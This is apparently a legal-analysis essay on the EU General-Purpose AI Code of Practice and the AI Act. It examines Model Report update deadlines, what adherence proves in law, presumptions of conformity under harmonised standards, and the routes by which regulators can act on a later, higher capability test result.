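The AI Office may soon expect more thorough testing. On 27 November 2026 it invited experts to a workshop, planned for January 2027, on the current state of the art in "embedded evaluations" (European Commission, *Call for participants*). In these evaluations, outside evaluators get employee-like access to a company's models, staff and documents over an extended period. If they become common, testing a model by prompting it for a week will look much less adequate than it did in 2025.

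Under Recital (i), readers should resolve doubts by interpreting every Measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing systemic risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies this approach to another part of the chapter, the duty to allocate responsibility for risks within a company. It starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, then considers the surrounding text and related law, and finally the purpose. It also takes account of proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have practical effect.

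The same approach can help determine how soon a developer must update a Model Report after a result contradicts it. The ordinary meaning of "a reasonable amount of time" gives little guidance, so the obvious comparison is with the chapter's other time limits.

| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| First Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and has an interim report |
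| Deliberate change to the model that requires an update | Update complete before the change reaches the market |
| Regular update for the most capable models | At least every six months, with exceptions |
| Evidence that undermines the report | "A reasonable amount of time" after the signatory becomes aware of it |
| AI Office's access to an update | Five business days after the signatory confirms the update |
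| First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | Five days after the signatory learns of the model's involvement |

The six-month rule does not apply if the model's capabilities have not changed since the last report. In the example, the model is the same as on the day of its release and only other people's knowledge of it has improved, so the open-ended deadline may be the only one that applies. The five-day limit for giving the AI Office an update does not force an earlier update, because it starts only when the signatory has approved the update internally.

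Purpose and proportionality suggest that roughly one to three months would be defensible for the complete update, provided that the developer checks the new result at once and restricts the model in the meantime if the danger is serious. A serious hacking capability calls for speed, but a proper retest may take the 20 business days that Appendix 3.4 mentions. This range is an inference from the rest of the chapter, and the AI Office could reasonably insist on less time.

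Interpreting the chapter in light of its aims can settle what "reasonable" or "appropriate" means in a given case, but it cannot easily turn a duty to minimise the risk of under-elicitation into a duty to eliminate it. A developer can also appeal to those aims, because Recital (c) requires effort in proportion to the risk.

The AI Office can clarify these terms without rewriting the Code. According to the European Commission, the office will review the text at least every two years and may issue guidance between reviews. Signatories can choose whether to sign an updated version, and they can withdraw at any time.

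At the pace that METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete would grow about a hundredfold in the two years between reviews. The chairs who led the drafting recognized this problem in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They asked for continuing guidance and, in very rare cases, emergency updates. They also worried that nobody at the AI Office had the job of following the latest developments in AI.

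### How closely practice has matched the Code

The European Commission reports that most of the relevant providers are implementing the Code, and that the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers since 2025 to improve their practices. Outsiders cannot easily check how well this has worked. The AI Office receives Model Reports with only the redactions that national security law requires, but the public gets at most a summary, and only as far as publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

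Researchers have therefore had to rely mainly on what companies choose to publish. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, by Stelling, Yang and colleagues, matched companies' documents to the chapter's Measures and separately listed the Measures with fewer than three relevant quotations. The quotations show that companies described a practice, but not whether they carried it out well.

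*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, reports evidence that the Code has affected the substance of those disclosures. Rishi Bommasani, one of the index's leaders, also helped write the Code. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that shortly before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its safety work lines up with the Code. That account is weak evidence on this point because it is the company's description of itself.

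The gap is easiest to see in elicitation and outside testing. Most developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison had published nothing about elicitation. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and earlier with Claude Sonnet 4, which is about a quarter of the time in the Code's example. Charnock and colleagues knew of no company that had allowed more than 20 business days. Outside evaluators also had not yet tried full access to the internals of a closed model. These findings date from January 2026, some months before enforcement began, so practice may have improved since.

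Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) argues that companies decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The first point is largely right, because the Code contains no general rule for when to stop. The second is too strong for signatories, because Measure 10.1 requires them to keep track of their key decisions and their reasons for choosing particular state-of-the-art methods. They must show both to the AI Office on request, but the public has no right to see them.

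*Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report from the research organisation GovAI, finds that developers have the same freedom in biological testing. They use different methods, baselines and reporting formats, so the AI Office cannot readily compare their results. The Office also has limited information about how developers respond to worrying findings that emerge before or after release. GovAI recommends that developers link each capability threshold to a named response in advance. In the hypothetical case, the AI Office would then know what the developer had promised to do once its model passed 50, and could check whether the developer had done it.

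## What does following the Code prove in law?

Suppose the developer in the example did everything the Code requires, but its model solved 30 exercises in the developer's own test and 62 in the university's. The developer's adherence to the Code is still evidence that it met its legal duties. The Commission must consider that evidence, but the AI Act does not require it to accept adherence as proof. Some summaries overstate the Code's legal force by confusing codes of practice with harmonised standards.

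### What Articles 53(4) and 55(2) provide

Two provisions, each three sentences long and almost identical in wording, govern what following the Code proves in law. Article 53(4) (current version in the European Commission's *Article 53*) covers the duties of all providers of general-purpose AI models, such as keeping technical documentation and having a copyright policy. Article 55(2) (in Holistic AI's *Article 55*) covers the four extra duties for models with systemic risk, including the duty to evaluate them.

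The opening sentence lets providers "rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A provider must still demonstrate that it complied with the duty itself, and the Code is one means of doing so. Neither article specifies whether a standard that covered only cybersecurity would also end reliance on the Code for model evaluations. Ending it would make little sense, because providers would then have neither a code nor a standard for their evaluations. Under Article 56(8), the AI Office encourages revisions of codes as standards emerge, so codes and standards may well coexist for a time.

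The next sentence concerns only harmonised standards. Complying with one "grants providers the presumption of conformity" as far as the standard covers the duty in question. Lawyers normally treat a contrast between neighbouring sentences as deliberate, and lawmakers could easily have added codes of practice here. The same distinction appears in Recital 117 of the Act, which the data-protection firm DATUREX reproduces. Under the recital, the presumption should apply only after the AI Office has assessed the standard as suitable. No harmonised standard for general-purpose AI models exists yet, so no provider of such a model has the presumption.

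Everyone else must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the European Commission then assesses. The sentence imposing this duty is badly worded. It applies to providers who do not adhere to an approved code *or* do not comply with a harmonised standard. Read literally, it would cover every provider, because no harmonised standard exists, and signatories would gain nothing from the Code. The sentence makes sense only if it means providers who do neither. The Commission reads it this way and says providers can choose between the Code and alternative means.

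### Evidence without a presumption

One of the Code's objectives, as given in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*, is to guide providers in demonstrating compliance, while recognising that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". Evidence that emerges later could therefore still count against a provider that followed the Code.

This clause does not by itself rule out a presumption of conformity, because such a presumption is not conclusive either. Lawmakers were clearer a year later, when they wrote in recital 41 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Recitals explain a law and do not create rules, but this one matches the wording of Articles 53(4) and 55(2), so there is little doubt that codes grant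 no presumption.

Following the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following a harmonised standard does. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* wrongly states that EU regulators "will assume" that providers who follow the Code meet the corresponding legal requirements. The mistake is understandable, since the European Commission itself writes that signatories "can show they comply with the AI Act by adhering to the code", which a hurried reader could easily take to mean that adherence proves compliance.

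Other summaries state the rule correctly. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the Code as guidance on how to comply. It adds that providers who do not adhere to the Code will have to demonstrate compliance in other ways and may face closer scrutiny. CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says only that adherence "may serve as evidence of compliance".

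### Who has to prove what

A presumption in the developer's favour would matter most when the evidence is evenly balanced, because it would decide the question for the developer. Following the Code creates no such presumption, so the Commission can weigh the developer's adherence directly against the university's result.

| Route | What the provider has to show | Where the Commission starts |
|---|---|---|
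| Harmonised standard (none yet) | That it met the standard | It presumes that the provider met the duties the standard covers, unless contrary evidence defeats the presumption |
| The Code | That it did what the Code requires | It accepts the Code as a suitable way to comply and looks at whether the provider followed it |
| Alternative means | That its own methods are adequate, and that it applied them | It assesses the methods themselves |

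This describes ordinary supervision, in which the provider has to show that it complies. Neither article assigns the burden of proof when the Commission wants to impose a fine. In EU competition cases, the Commission has to prove the infringement before it can fine a company, and the Court of Justice would probably require the same under the AI Act. A developer with little evidence that it followed the Code would therefore not automatically lose such a case, but it would have little to rebut the Commission's evidence with.

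A signatory still has an advantage over a company that did not sign, such as Meta, which has to defend both its choice of methods and how it carried them out. A signatory can cite the Commission's view that the Code covers the legal duties, and can then concentrate on showing that it followed the Code.

Much of this advantage disappears in a dispute about elicitation. The Code and Article 55(1) both require state-of-the-art evaluations, so to show that it followed the Code, the developer must prove roughly what it would have to prove if the Code didn't exist. If it allowed one attempt at each exercise when competent testers were allowing ten, it cannot answer the score of 62 by citing the Code, because the same facts suggest that it did not follow the Code.

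The Code is more useful to a developer where it is specific. Suppose a developer gave qualified outside evaluators 20 business days to test a model, and a critic says they needed 40. The developer can reply that the Code gives 20 business days as an example of appropriate testing time for most risks. The critic would then have to explain why testing this model required more time.

Few of the Code's provisions on testing are that specific. Under Article 56(4), codes should contain "key performance indicators as appropriate", meaning measurable targets. According to CADE, the Commission noted that the Code has no formal indicators but considered its reporting commitments adequate for now. Without measurable targets, a developer and the AI Office can disagree in good faith even about whether the developer followed the Code.

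### Signing and following

By signing the Code, a company makes a promise about its future conduct, but the signature doesn't prove anything about how a particular model was tested. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) refer to providers who "adhere" to a code, and a company that signed in August 2025 and then ran a careless test did not adhere to it in that test. A developer can also stop adhering later. If it ignored the score of 62, it could still cite the Code to defend its original evaluation, but not what it did afterwards.

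It is less clear what happens to a company that never signed the Code but tests exactly as it prescribes. The sentence that lets providers rely on codes does not mention a signature, so the company could argue that it can rely on the Code. But Article 56(7) lets the AI Office "invite" providers to adhere, which suggests that adherence involves a formal step. Not having signed would probably matter little in a dispute about a test, because the company could present the same methods as alternative means and point out that the Commission already considers them adequate. However, it might not get the lighter supervision that the Commission has promised to providers that adhere.

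Providers can also adhere to only part of the Code. Article 56(7) lets providers whose models do not present systemic risk adhere only to the parts covering the duties in Article 53. xAI instead signed only the Safety and Security chapter. No provision addresses that choice, but the Commission has accepted it.

A signatory that breaks the Code does not automatically breach the Act. The European Commission writes in its questions and answers on the Code that the Code "does not impose obligations". A signatory that departs from one Measure might still meet its legal duty in another way, for instance by replacing outside evaluators with an internal team that is more skilled and has fuller access to the model. It would then have to show that the substitute was adequate, much as a company that had not signed the Code would.

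The Commission can answer that defence because it also maintains that the Code does not extend the duties in the Act. If that is correct, the Measures describe what the Act already requires, and a provider that did less will find it hard to argue that it complied with the Act. The Commission could use the same argument against Meta. It could not accuse Meta of breaking a code that Meta never signed, but it could use the Code as a guide to adequate testing.

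### When is a code "approved"?

The sentence on alternative means exempts providers that adhere to an "approved" code of practice, but since July 2026 the Act has contained no procedure for approving one.

The original Article 56(6), which ai-act-law.eu reproduces, had two procedures. In the first, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of representatives from the member states, assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and published their assessment. In the second, the Commission could "approve" a code and give it "general validity within the Union" by adopting an implementing act, a binding measure supervised by a committee of member states. The Act did not define general validity, but such approval might have made the Code the standard for judging companies that had refused to sign.

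The Commission did not use its power to approve the Code by implementing act, and the 2026 amendment removed that power. Under the new version in Holistic AI's *Article 56*, the Commission assesses whether a code covers the duties, "taking utmost account of the opinion of the Board", and publishes its assessment. Lawmakers explained in recital 41 that codes have too little legal effect to need such approval. But they did not change Articles 53(4) and 55(2), and the Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still contains the words "approved code of practice".

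If "approved" means approved by implementing act, no approved code exists and the Commission can no longer create one. OpenAI and Google would then have to demonstrate alternative means of compliance, just as Meta does. Article 56(6) supports this reading because it used "approve" only for implementing acts, and lawmakers could easily have changed the word elsewhere when they rewrote that paragraph. However, the reading would make the exemption for signatories meaningless. It also conflicts with recital 41, under which providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate".

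"Approved" may therefore mean "assessed as adequate". The Commission uses the two interchangeably, and in its questions and answers it promises the benefits of adherence to those who follow a code "assessed as adequate". A recital cannot override an article, but here it would only explain a word that the Act leaves undefined. The amendment contains other slips, which makes it more plausible that "approved" was left in by mistake. Recital 41 refers to Article 54(2), which concerns authorised representatives, where lawmakers evidently meant Article 55(2). Article 56(9) still mentions the AI Office's assessment under paragraph 6, although paragraph 6 now gives that task to the Commission.

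The word "approved" can also be read as having a narrower role. Providers may rely on any code "within the meaning of Article 56", and "approved" appears only in the sentence on alternative means. On this reading, a signatory to an unapproved code could offer its adherence as evidence but would also have to argue that its methods were adequate. This would add little work, because the signatory could cite the Commission's favourable assessment of the Code.

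"Assessed as adequate" is the most convincing meaning, and the Commission, which enforces these rules, already applies it, though the Court of Justice could still disagree if a case reached it. Lawyers have used the word loosely from the start. Baker McKenzie (2025) wrote that the Commission had confirmed the Code's "formal approval" on 1 August 2025, which is accurate only if an assessment counts as an approval. The answer affects how much the developer in the example has to explain to the Commission, but its adherence would be only evidence on any of these readings.

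### The adequacy opinion of August 2025

On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion on the Code, and opinions have no binding force under the EU treaties. According to CADE, the Commission found that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, and could reassess it later. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* reports that the Commission based its finding on Article 56(6) and expected a separate assessment from the AI Board. The Commission now states that both it and the Board have confirmed the Code as an adequate tool.

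The Board's role in the 2025 assessment mattered more than it would now, because the original Article 56(6) had the AI Office and the Board assess the Code together. Now the Board advises and the Commission decides. The new paragraph does not require the Commission to repeat the 2025 assessment, but the Commission and the Board must regularly evaluate whether the Code is achieving its objectives.

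The opinion gives the developer limited help against the score of 62. The Commission assessed the Code three weeks after its publication, so it could not have judged whether any particular company later applied it well. The legal question was also only whether the Code *covers* the duties. The amended Article 50(7) has the Commission assess whether "adherence" to codes on labelling AI-generated content is "adequate to ensure compliance". That wording, which lawmakers did not use for general-purpose AI models, comes closer to a finding that a provider who follows the code has done enough.

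The Commission assessed the first labelling code in much the same way, shortly before the amendment took effect. Morais Leitão's *European Commission confirms the Code of Practice as an appropriate instrument* reports that the Commission issued an opinion on 8 July 2026 that the labelling code adequately covers the relevant duties, and that the AI Board endorsed the opinion the next day. The Commission therefore seems to consider an opinion enough for providers to rely on a code.

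Later test results may also be evidence about the Code itself. If several developers had followed it carefully and outsiders then found dangerous capabilities in each of their models, the Commission would have good reason to doubt that the Code was still adequate. If a code proves inadequate, Article 56(9) allows the Commission to set common rules by implementing act, and those rules would bind both signatories and non-signatories.

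### Can a signatory hold the Commission to its promises?

The Commission has promised signatories that its enforcement will be "focused on monitoring their adherence to the Code", according to its questions and answers, last updated on 20 July 2026. It also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The AI Office added that it "will not reproach them for violating the AI Act".

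A developer that later faced enforcement might argue that these promises created a legitimate expectation. EU courts protect such an expectation when an authority has given precise, unconditional and consistent assurances, unless the expectation contradicts a clear legal rule. When the Commission publishes guidance on how it will use its discretion, the courts expect it to follow that guidance or give good reasons for departing from it.

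The promise about the first year is the more precise of the two. Suppose the developer signed in August 2025, released its model in October, and had not yet built the software it needed to fine-tune the model for testing. If the Commission tried to fine it for that gap in 2027, the developer could fairly object that the AI Office had promised not to fault signatories for incomplete implementation. The objection would be weaker if the developer had concealed the gap, because the AI Office assumed signatories' good faith and offered to work with them towards full compliance. The promise would not excuse a gap that remained after 2 August 2026, when the first year ended.

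Even within that year, the promise could not make an inadequate evaluation lawful, because the duties in Article 55 already applied and the Act does not empower the AI Office to suspend them. At most, the promise limits the Commission's discretion to pursue past breaches.

The Commission's promise to focus on adherence is too general to guarantee any particular conclusion. The Commission also says that its July 2025 guidelines are not legally binding and that "a case-by-case assessment will always be necessary". A signatory could object if the Commission ignored its adherence, or treated it more harshly than another signatory in the same position without a good reason, but it could not insist that the Commission disregard the 62.

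A signatory might have a better claim if the Commission changed its mind about the Code. Suppose a developer followed every Measure in 2026, and in 2028 the Commission decided that the Code had required too little elicitation. The Commission could require more from then on, because its opinion left room for reassessment. But if it treated the developer's 2026 evaluation as a breach merely because the Code had been too lenient, the developer could reply that the Commission had called the Code adequate at the time. That argument would carry weight against a finding of infringement or a fine, but much less against an order to add safeguards to a model that had turned out to be dangerous.

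## What is a presumption of conformity, and when does contrary evidence defeat it?

A presumption of conformity shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. If a manufacturer has followed a harmonised standard, the authorities have to "disprove conformity", in the European Commission's words. No such standard covers general-purpose AI models yet, but EU courts have ruled on how the presumption works in cases about a lawnmower and crushed rock.

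### How a standard gets its legal effect

EU product laws usually set only general aims, called essential requirements. The Machinery Directive, for instance, required machine guards to "be located at an adequate distance from the danger zone" but gave no figure. Three private European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, write the technical detail, and manufacturers do not have to use their standards.

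Under Regulation 1025/2012, the European Commission asks one or more European standardisation organisations for a standard, specifies what it must contain and sets a deadline. The organisation drafts the text by consensus. The Commission then checks the draft against its request and, if the standard satisfies the legal requirements it aims to cover, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. The presumption of conformity starts with that publication. Under the Commission's *OJEU CITATION EC CHECKLIST*, officials should find deficient standards before publication rather than rely on later objections.

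The manufacturer can then design its product to the standard, declare that it conforms and attach the CE marking. National market surveillance authorities may still buy a sample, test it and take the product off the market. The Commission explains the system in its *Blue Guide* (2020), which manufacturers sometimes cite in disputes.

The AI Act extends this system to AI. Under Article 40 (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*), general-purpose models that conform to harmonised standards "or parts thereof" are presumed to meet the Act's duties, but only as far as those standards cover them. A developer could therefore follow only the part of a standard on model evaluations and gain a presumption for that duty alone.

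If the standards bodies fail to deliver a suitable standard, the European Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and these create the same presumption. *Article 41* allows this only if the Commission has requested a standard and the bodies have refused, missed the deadline, departed from the request or dealt inadequately with fundamental rights. The Commission must also have published no reference to a suitable standard and expect to publish none within a reasonable period.

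### A lawnmower that failed a newer test

*GGP Italy v Commission* (2017), a General Court case, concerned an authority that relied on a stricter test than the one the manufacturer had used. GGP, an Italian company, sold an electric lawnmower in Latvia and other EU countries. In September 2012 it declared that the mower met the Machinery Directive, after the testing company TÜV Rheinland had examined it against a harmonised standard from 2006. That standard set no exact minimum distance between the blade and the rear wall of its housing, but a revised standard from 2010 required 120 mm.

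In 2013 the Latvian consumer authority obtained some of the mowers, and a Slovenian laboratory measured a distance of 87 mm. The authority argued that the 2010 standard represented the "state of the art" and that the mower was not as safe as that standard required. It announced that it would ban sales. In 2015 the Commission found the ban justified, and GGP asked the court to annul that decision.

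GGP won. When the Commission published the 2010 standard's reference in April 2011, it gave no separate end date for the 2006 standard. According to a note in the Official Journal, the presumption from an old standard generally lasts until the standards body withdraws it. The body withdrew the 2006 standard on 1 September 2013, after GGP had stopped making the mower. Manufacturers could therefore rely on either standard, including the less demanding one, for almost 29 months. The court based its ruling partly on legal certainty, the principle that people must be able to foresee how the law will apply to them.

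The court wrote that conformity with the standard gave "merely a presumption", and it did not find that the mower was safe. It wrote that the authorities could still have acted if they had proved that the mower breached the essential requirements themselves. They had proved only that it fell short of a newer standard. A test showing that a user's foot could reach the blade might have been enough. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/1892* (2018) reversed the Commission's earlier position and declared Latvia's ban unjustified. Latvia had confirmed that it assessed the mower only under the 2010 standard, and it could not show that GGP had applied the 2006 standard incorrectly.

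The same reasoning could help an AI developer. Suppose a harmonised standard prescribed one attempt at each hacking exercise, and a revised standard prescribed ten. If the old standard still gave a presumption when the developer tested its model, the university's score of 62 under the new method would not by itself defeat that presumption. The Commission would have to prove that the developer had breached Article 55.

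The comparison is imperfect because the mower measured 87 mm under either standard, and only the required distance changed, to 120 mm. A better test of an AI model changes the measurement, so the result of 62 is new information about the model.

Another difference favours the developer. The Machinery Directive regulated the machine, so proof that a mower could easily cut a user's foot would have shown that the mower broke the law. The duty to evaluate in Article 55 concerns methods, so the 62 alone would not be enough, and the Commission would need evidence that the developer had tested badly.

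### Can a later test by another method count?

*James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited*, which the Court of Justice decided in 2016, began with cracks in the floors and ceilings of a youth centre in Dublin. The builder, James Elliott, spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued Irish Asphalt, which had supplied the crushed rock under the floors. The Irish High Court found that pyrite, a mineral in the rock, had caused the damage. Tests on rock taken from the finished building showed that it failed the relevant standard, particularly on sulphur content.

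The Irish Supreme Court asked whether such tests could prove a breach of the standard. The standard specified a method for measuring sulphur, so the supplier could argue that only tests done by that method, when the rock was produced or supplied, counted. The Court of Justice ruled that the standard did not bind a national court in a contract dispute on how a breach must be proved or when the tests must be done. The directive behind the standard governed access to the market and left the rules of evidence in contract cases to national law.

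For the same reason, the presumption did not require the Irish courts to find that the rock was of acceptable quality under the contract. The presumption existed only to let conforming products circulate freely in the EU. If a customer sued an AI developer for supplying a model that did not match the contract, a presumption of conformity would probably not require the court to find that the model matched it.

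The Irish court also asked how to rebut the presumption when it does apply, and whether that too would require the prescribed tests. The Court of Justice did not answer because the presumption did not apply to the contract. *GGP Italy* establishes that the authority has the burden of proof, but it does not settle which methods the authority may use. The better view is that any reliable method should count, because the authority has to disprove conformity with the law, and the legal requirements do not depend on which test a standard prescribes.

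The judgment also held that harmonised standards form part of EU law, even though private organisations write them, because the Commission initiates and monitors the work and publication of their references gives them legal effect. The Court of Justice can therefore interpret them. If a future standard required "adequate elicitation" and a developer disagreed with the Commission about what that meant, the Court, rather than the engineers who wrote the phrase, would make the final decision.

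### What the contrary evidence has to show

A later test can show that the product never met the standard, that the standard is deficient, or that the danger lies outside what the standard covers. The law treats each case differently. The AI Act already requires national authorities to distinguish between the first two cases for AI systems. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*, an authority that restricts a system must tell the Commission whether the system failed the requirements or the standard had shortcomings. That article does not apply to general-purpose models, but the distinction would matter just as much for them.

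**The product never met the standard.** In this case the presumption never existed, so the authority has nothing to rebut. If a standard required ten attempts at each exercise and the developer allowed only one, its position would be the same as if there were no standard. The 62 might prompt the Commission to investigate, but the developer's own logs would be the decisive evidence.

A developer may follow a standard exactly and still get a misleading result because the prescribed method is weak. The remedy is a formal objection under Article 11 of Regulation 1025/2012, in which a member state or the European Parliament explains in detail to the Commission why the standard does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission consults experts or the relevant committee, then keeps the reference in the Official Journal, restricts it or withdraws it. It can also ask the standards body to revise the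 text. The university could not lodge an objection itself and would have to persuade a member state or the Parliament to do so.

*Article 81* of the AI Act requires the European Commission to use this procedure when it upholds a national measure against an AI system and attributes the system's non-compliance to shortcomings in a standard.

Withdrawing a reference would probably affect only later conduct. In *GGP Italy*, the old standard kept its effect until the date set for its withdrawal, so a developer that relied on a standard in 2029 should keep its presumption for that year even if the Commission withdrew the reference in 2030. The Commission could act against the developer before withdrawing the reference, but it would have to prove that following the standard had not been enough.

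The presumption has no bearing on a dispute about a danger that the standard does not cover. A developer that followed a standard on hacking tests could not use the presumption to answer evidence that its model helps people make biological weapons. The Commission plans for each AI standard with a published reference to have an annex that matches its clauses to the requirements of the AI Act, which should make it easier to see what the standard covers.

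There could still be disputes over what a standard covers. The 2006 lawnmower standard set no minimum distance at the rear of the blade, yet the General Court accepted that the presumption extended to the requirements on guards. A developer might similarly argue that a standard on "cyber offence" covers every kind of hacking, including kinds that its prescribed exercises leave out. The Commission could prevent that argument by insisting on a precise annex.

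A product can also comply with the law itself and still be dangerous. The European Commission's *Article 82* covers such cases among high-risk AI systems, which include some used in recruitment. If a national authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the AI Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest, the authority must require the company responsible to remove that risk. The Commission then decides whether the national measure was justified.

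Article 82 could apply to a high-risk recruitment system built on the developer's general-purpose model, but not to the model alone. To act on the model itself, the Commission would use its powers under Article 93, which also allow it to request safeguards without finding that the developer broke a duty. A presumption of conformity would therefore give the developer little protection against a measure based on the danger the model poses.

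### Where standards for general-purpose models stand

Article 40 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to request standards "without undue delay", including standards for general-purpose models. But the request it sent to CEN and CENELEC under the Act covers only the rules for high-risk systems, including those on risk management, data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity.

The Commission appears to have deliberately postponed standards for AI models. In *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in November that the Commission wanted to test the Code of Practice first and that companies might have no standards until at least 2030. According to Digital Watch's *The implementation of the EU AI Act*, the Commission has indicated that it will work with standards bodies on documentation, evaluation and risk management. There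 is no public sign that it has since formally requested standards for models, or that anyone is drafting a harmonised standard for them.

Under Article 41, the Commission also cannot fall back on common specifications for models until it has requested a standard.

Work on the high-risk standards suggests that the ordinary process would be slow. *Standard Setting*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes the drafting as behind schedule. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the two bodies took exceptional measures to have the standards available by the end of 2026. One was to ask for a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts.

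CEN-CENELEC adopted a quality management standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). Adoption alone does not create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission must still assess the standard and publish a reference to it.

The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that a Commission proposal from October 2026 would cut the average time to set a standard from six years to four. It would also clarify when the Commission can use common specifications and allow interim results of standards work to support conformity.

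The proposed law would replace Regulation 1025/2012 altogether, so the procedures for requests and objections could change (Adach, *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, 2026). In December 2026, small-business groups were calling for stronger representation of smaller firms (SBS, *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation*, 2026).

### What a published standard would change

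Suppose that CEN and CENELEC publish a standard in 2030 for testing whether models can hack, and the Commission lists it in the Official Journal. The developer follows the standard and gets a score of 30, and the university later gets 62. The developer would have the presumption of conformity, but how much that helps would depend on how the standard describes the test.

A standard could fix the method by prescribing 100 exercises, ten attempts at each and a list of permitted tools. The developer could then prove compliance from its logs, and two laboratories could compare their results. But the method would soon become outdated. Suppose that when the standard is published, a model scores 30 with the prescribed method and 33 with the best available method. With the best method available at the time, the same model scores 45 a year later and 62 after two years, but it still scores 30 with the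 prescribed method. If the danger level is 50, then from some point in the second year, a developer that followed the standard would wrongly conclude that the model was below that level.

Fixed test methods suit many ordinary products. When the Commission requested the standard for crushed rock, it asked CEN to name, in general, only one test method for each characteristic. A better instrument does not increase the sulphur content of a rock sample, but each improvement in elicitation can raise a model's score.

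If an outdated standard remained in force alongside its replacement for 29 months, as in the lawnmower case, it would be a serious problem for AI. At the pace METR measured, the tasks that models can complete would become about 250 times longer in that time. The Commission could avoid a long overlap by publishing an earlier end date for the old standard, which the General Court accepted as a possibility.

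The Commission would also have an argument that Latvia lacked. The Machinery Directive required an "adequate" distance, whereas Article 55 expressly requires protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. If competent testers had clearly better methods when the developer ran its test, the Commission could try to rebut the presumption by proving that the prescribed method no longer met this requirement. The developer would reply that the Commission could have withdrawn the reference from the Official Journal but had not. No court has decided such a case, but the reply would be strong if the developer ran the test a month after the better methods appeared, and less convincing if it had known for two years that the prescribed method missed dangerous capabilities.

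A standard could instead require state-of-the-art elicitation without prescribing the technique. It would go out of date more slowly, because its demands would rise as methods improved, without a rewrite of the text. But the presumption would help the developer less. To show that it had met the standard, the developer would have to prove that its methods were state of the art, which is roughly what it has to prove today, with or without the Code.

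A standard for models might require less than the Code. The requirements for high-risk systems refer to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art, and standards bodies work by consensus, whereas the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. If the drafters of a standard settled on methods that most developers already accepted, a developer could use a test that would not satisfy the Code and still gain a presumption of conformity.

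The drafters could combine the two approaches by setting a minimum, such as ten attempts at each exercise and a test of a fine-tuned version of the model, and requiring the developer to add any better methods available at the time. The developer could prove from its logs that it had met the minimum, so a dispute would concern only what it should have added.

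## What must a later test show before regulators can act on it?

The university's score of 62 can lead the European Commission to question the developer, test the model itself and then perhaps request safeguards or the model's withdrawal, but it does not oblige any regulator to act. Each step has its own legal conditions, and an outsider's higher score is not enough to meet all of them.

| Step | Who can take it | Legal trigger |
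|---|---|---|
| Complaint (Article 89) | Companies that build AI systems on the model | A reasoned allegation that the provider broke the Act |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | The scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission | A need for the information to assess compliance |
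| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office | Too little information to assess compliance, or a systemic risk to investigate |
| Request for safeguards (Article 93) | The Commission | Serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, arising from an Article 92 evaluation |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | The Commission | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
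| Binding commitments (Article 93) | The Commission | The provider offers, in a structured dialogue, to reduce a systemic risk |

### How a result reaches the AI Office

The university has no formal right to complain about the developer. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89* gives that right to downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on someone else's model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) encourages them to attach evidence. There is also a general complaints form, but the Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55, including the duty to evaluate in Article 55.

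A company that had built a product on the developer's model could submit the 62 with its own complaint. It would have to give its name, and PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that the developer could gain access to the file, so few companies will want to accuse a supplier they depend on.

People who work with a provider can report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool. They may know things that no outside test can reveal, for example that the provider's staff once scored 55 with a fine-tuned version and omitted that run from the Model Report.

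Everyone else depends on the AI Office choosing to investigate. Under the European Commission's *Recital 162*, the Office can do so on its own initiative after monitoring, or at the request of national market surveillance authorities. The university can publish its result or send it to the Office, but the Office has no duty to pursue it.

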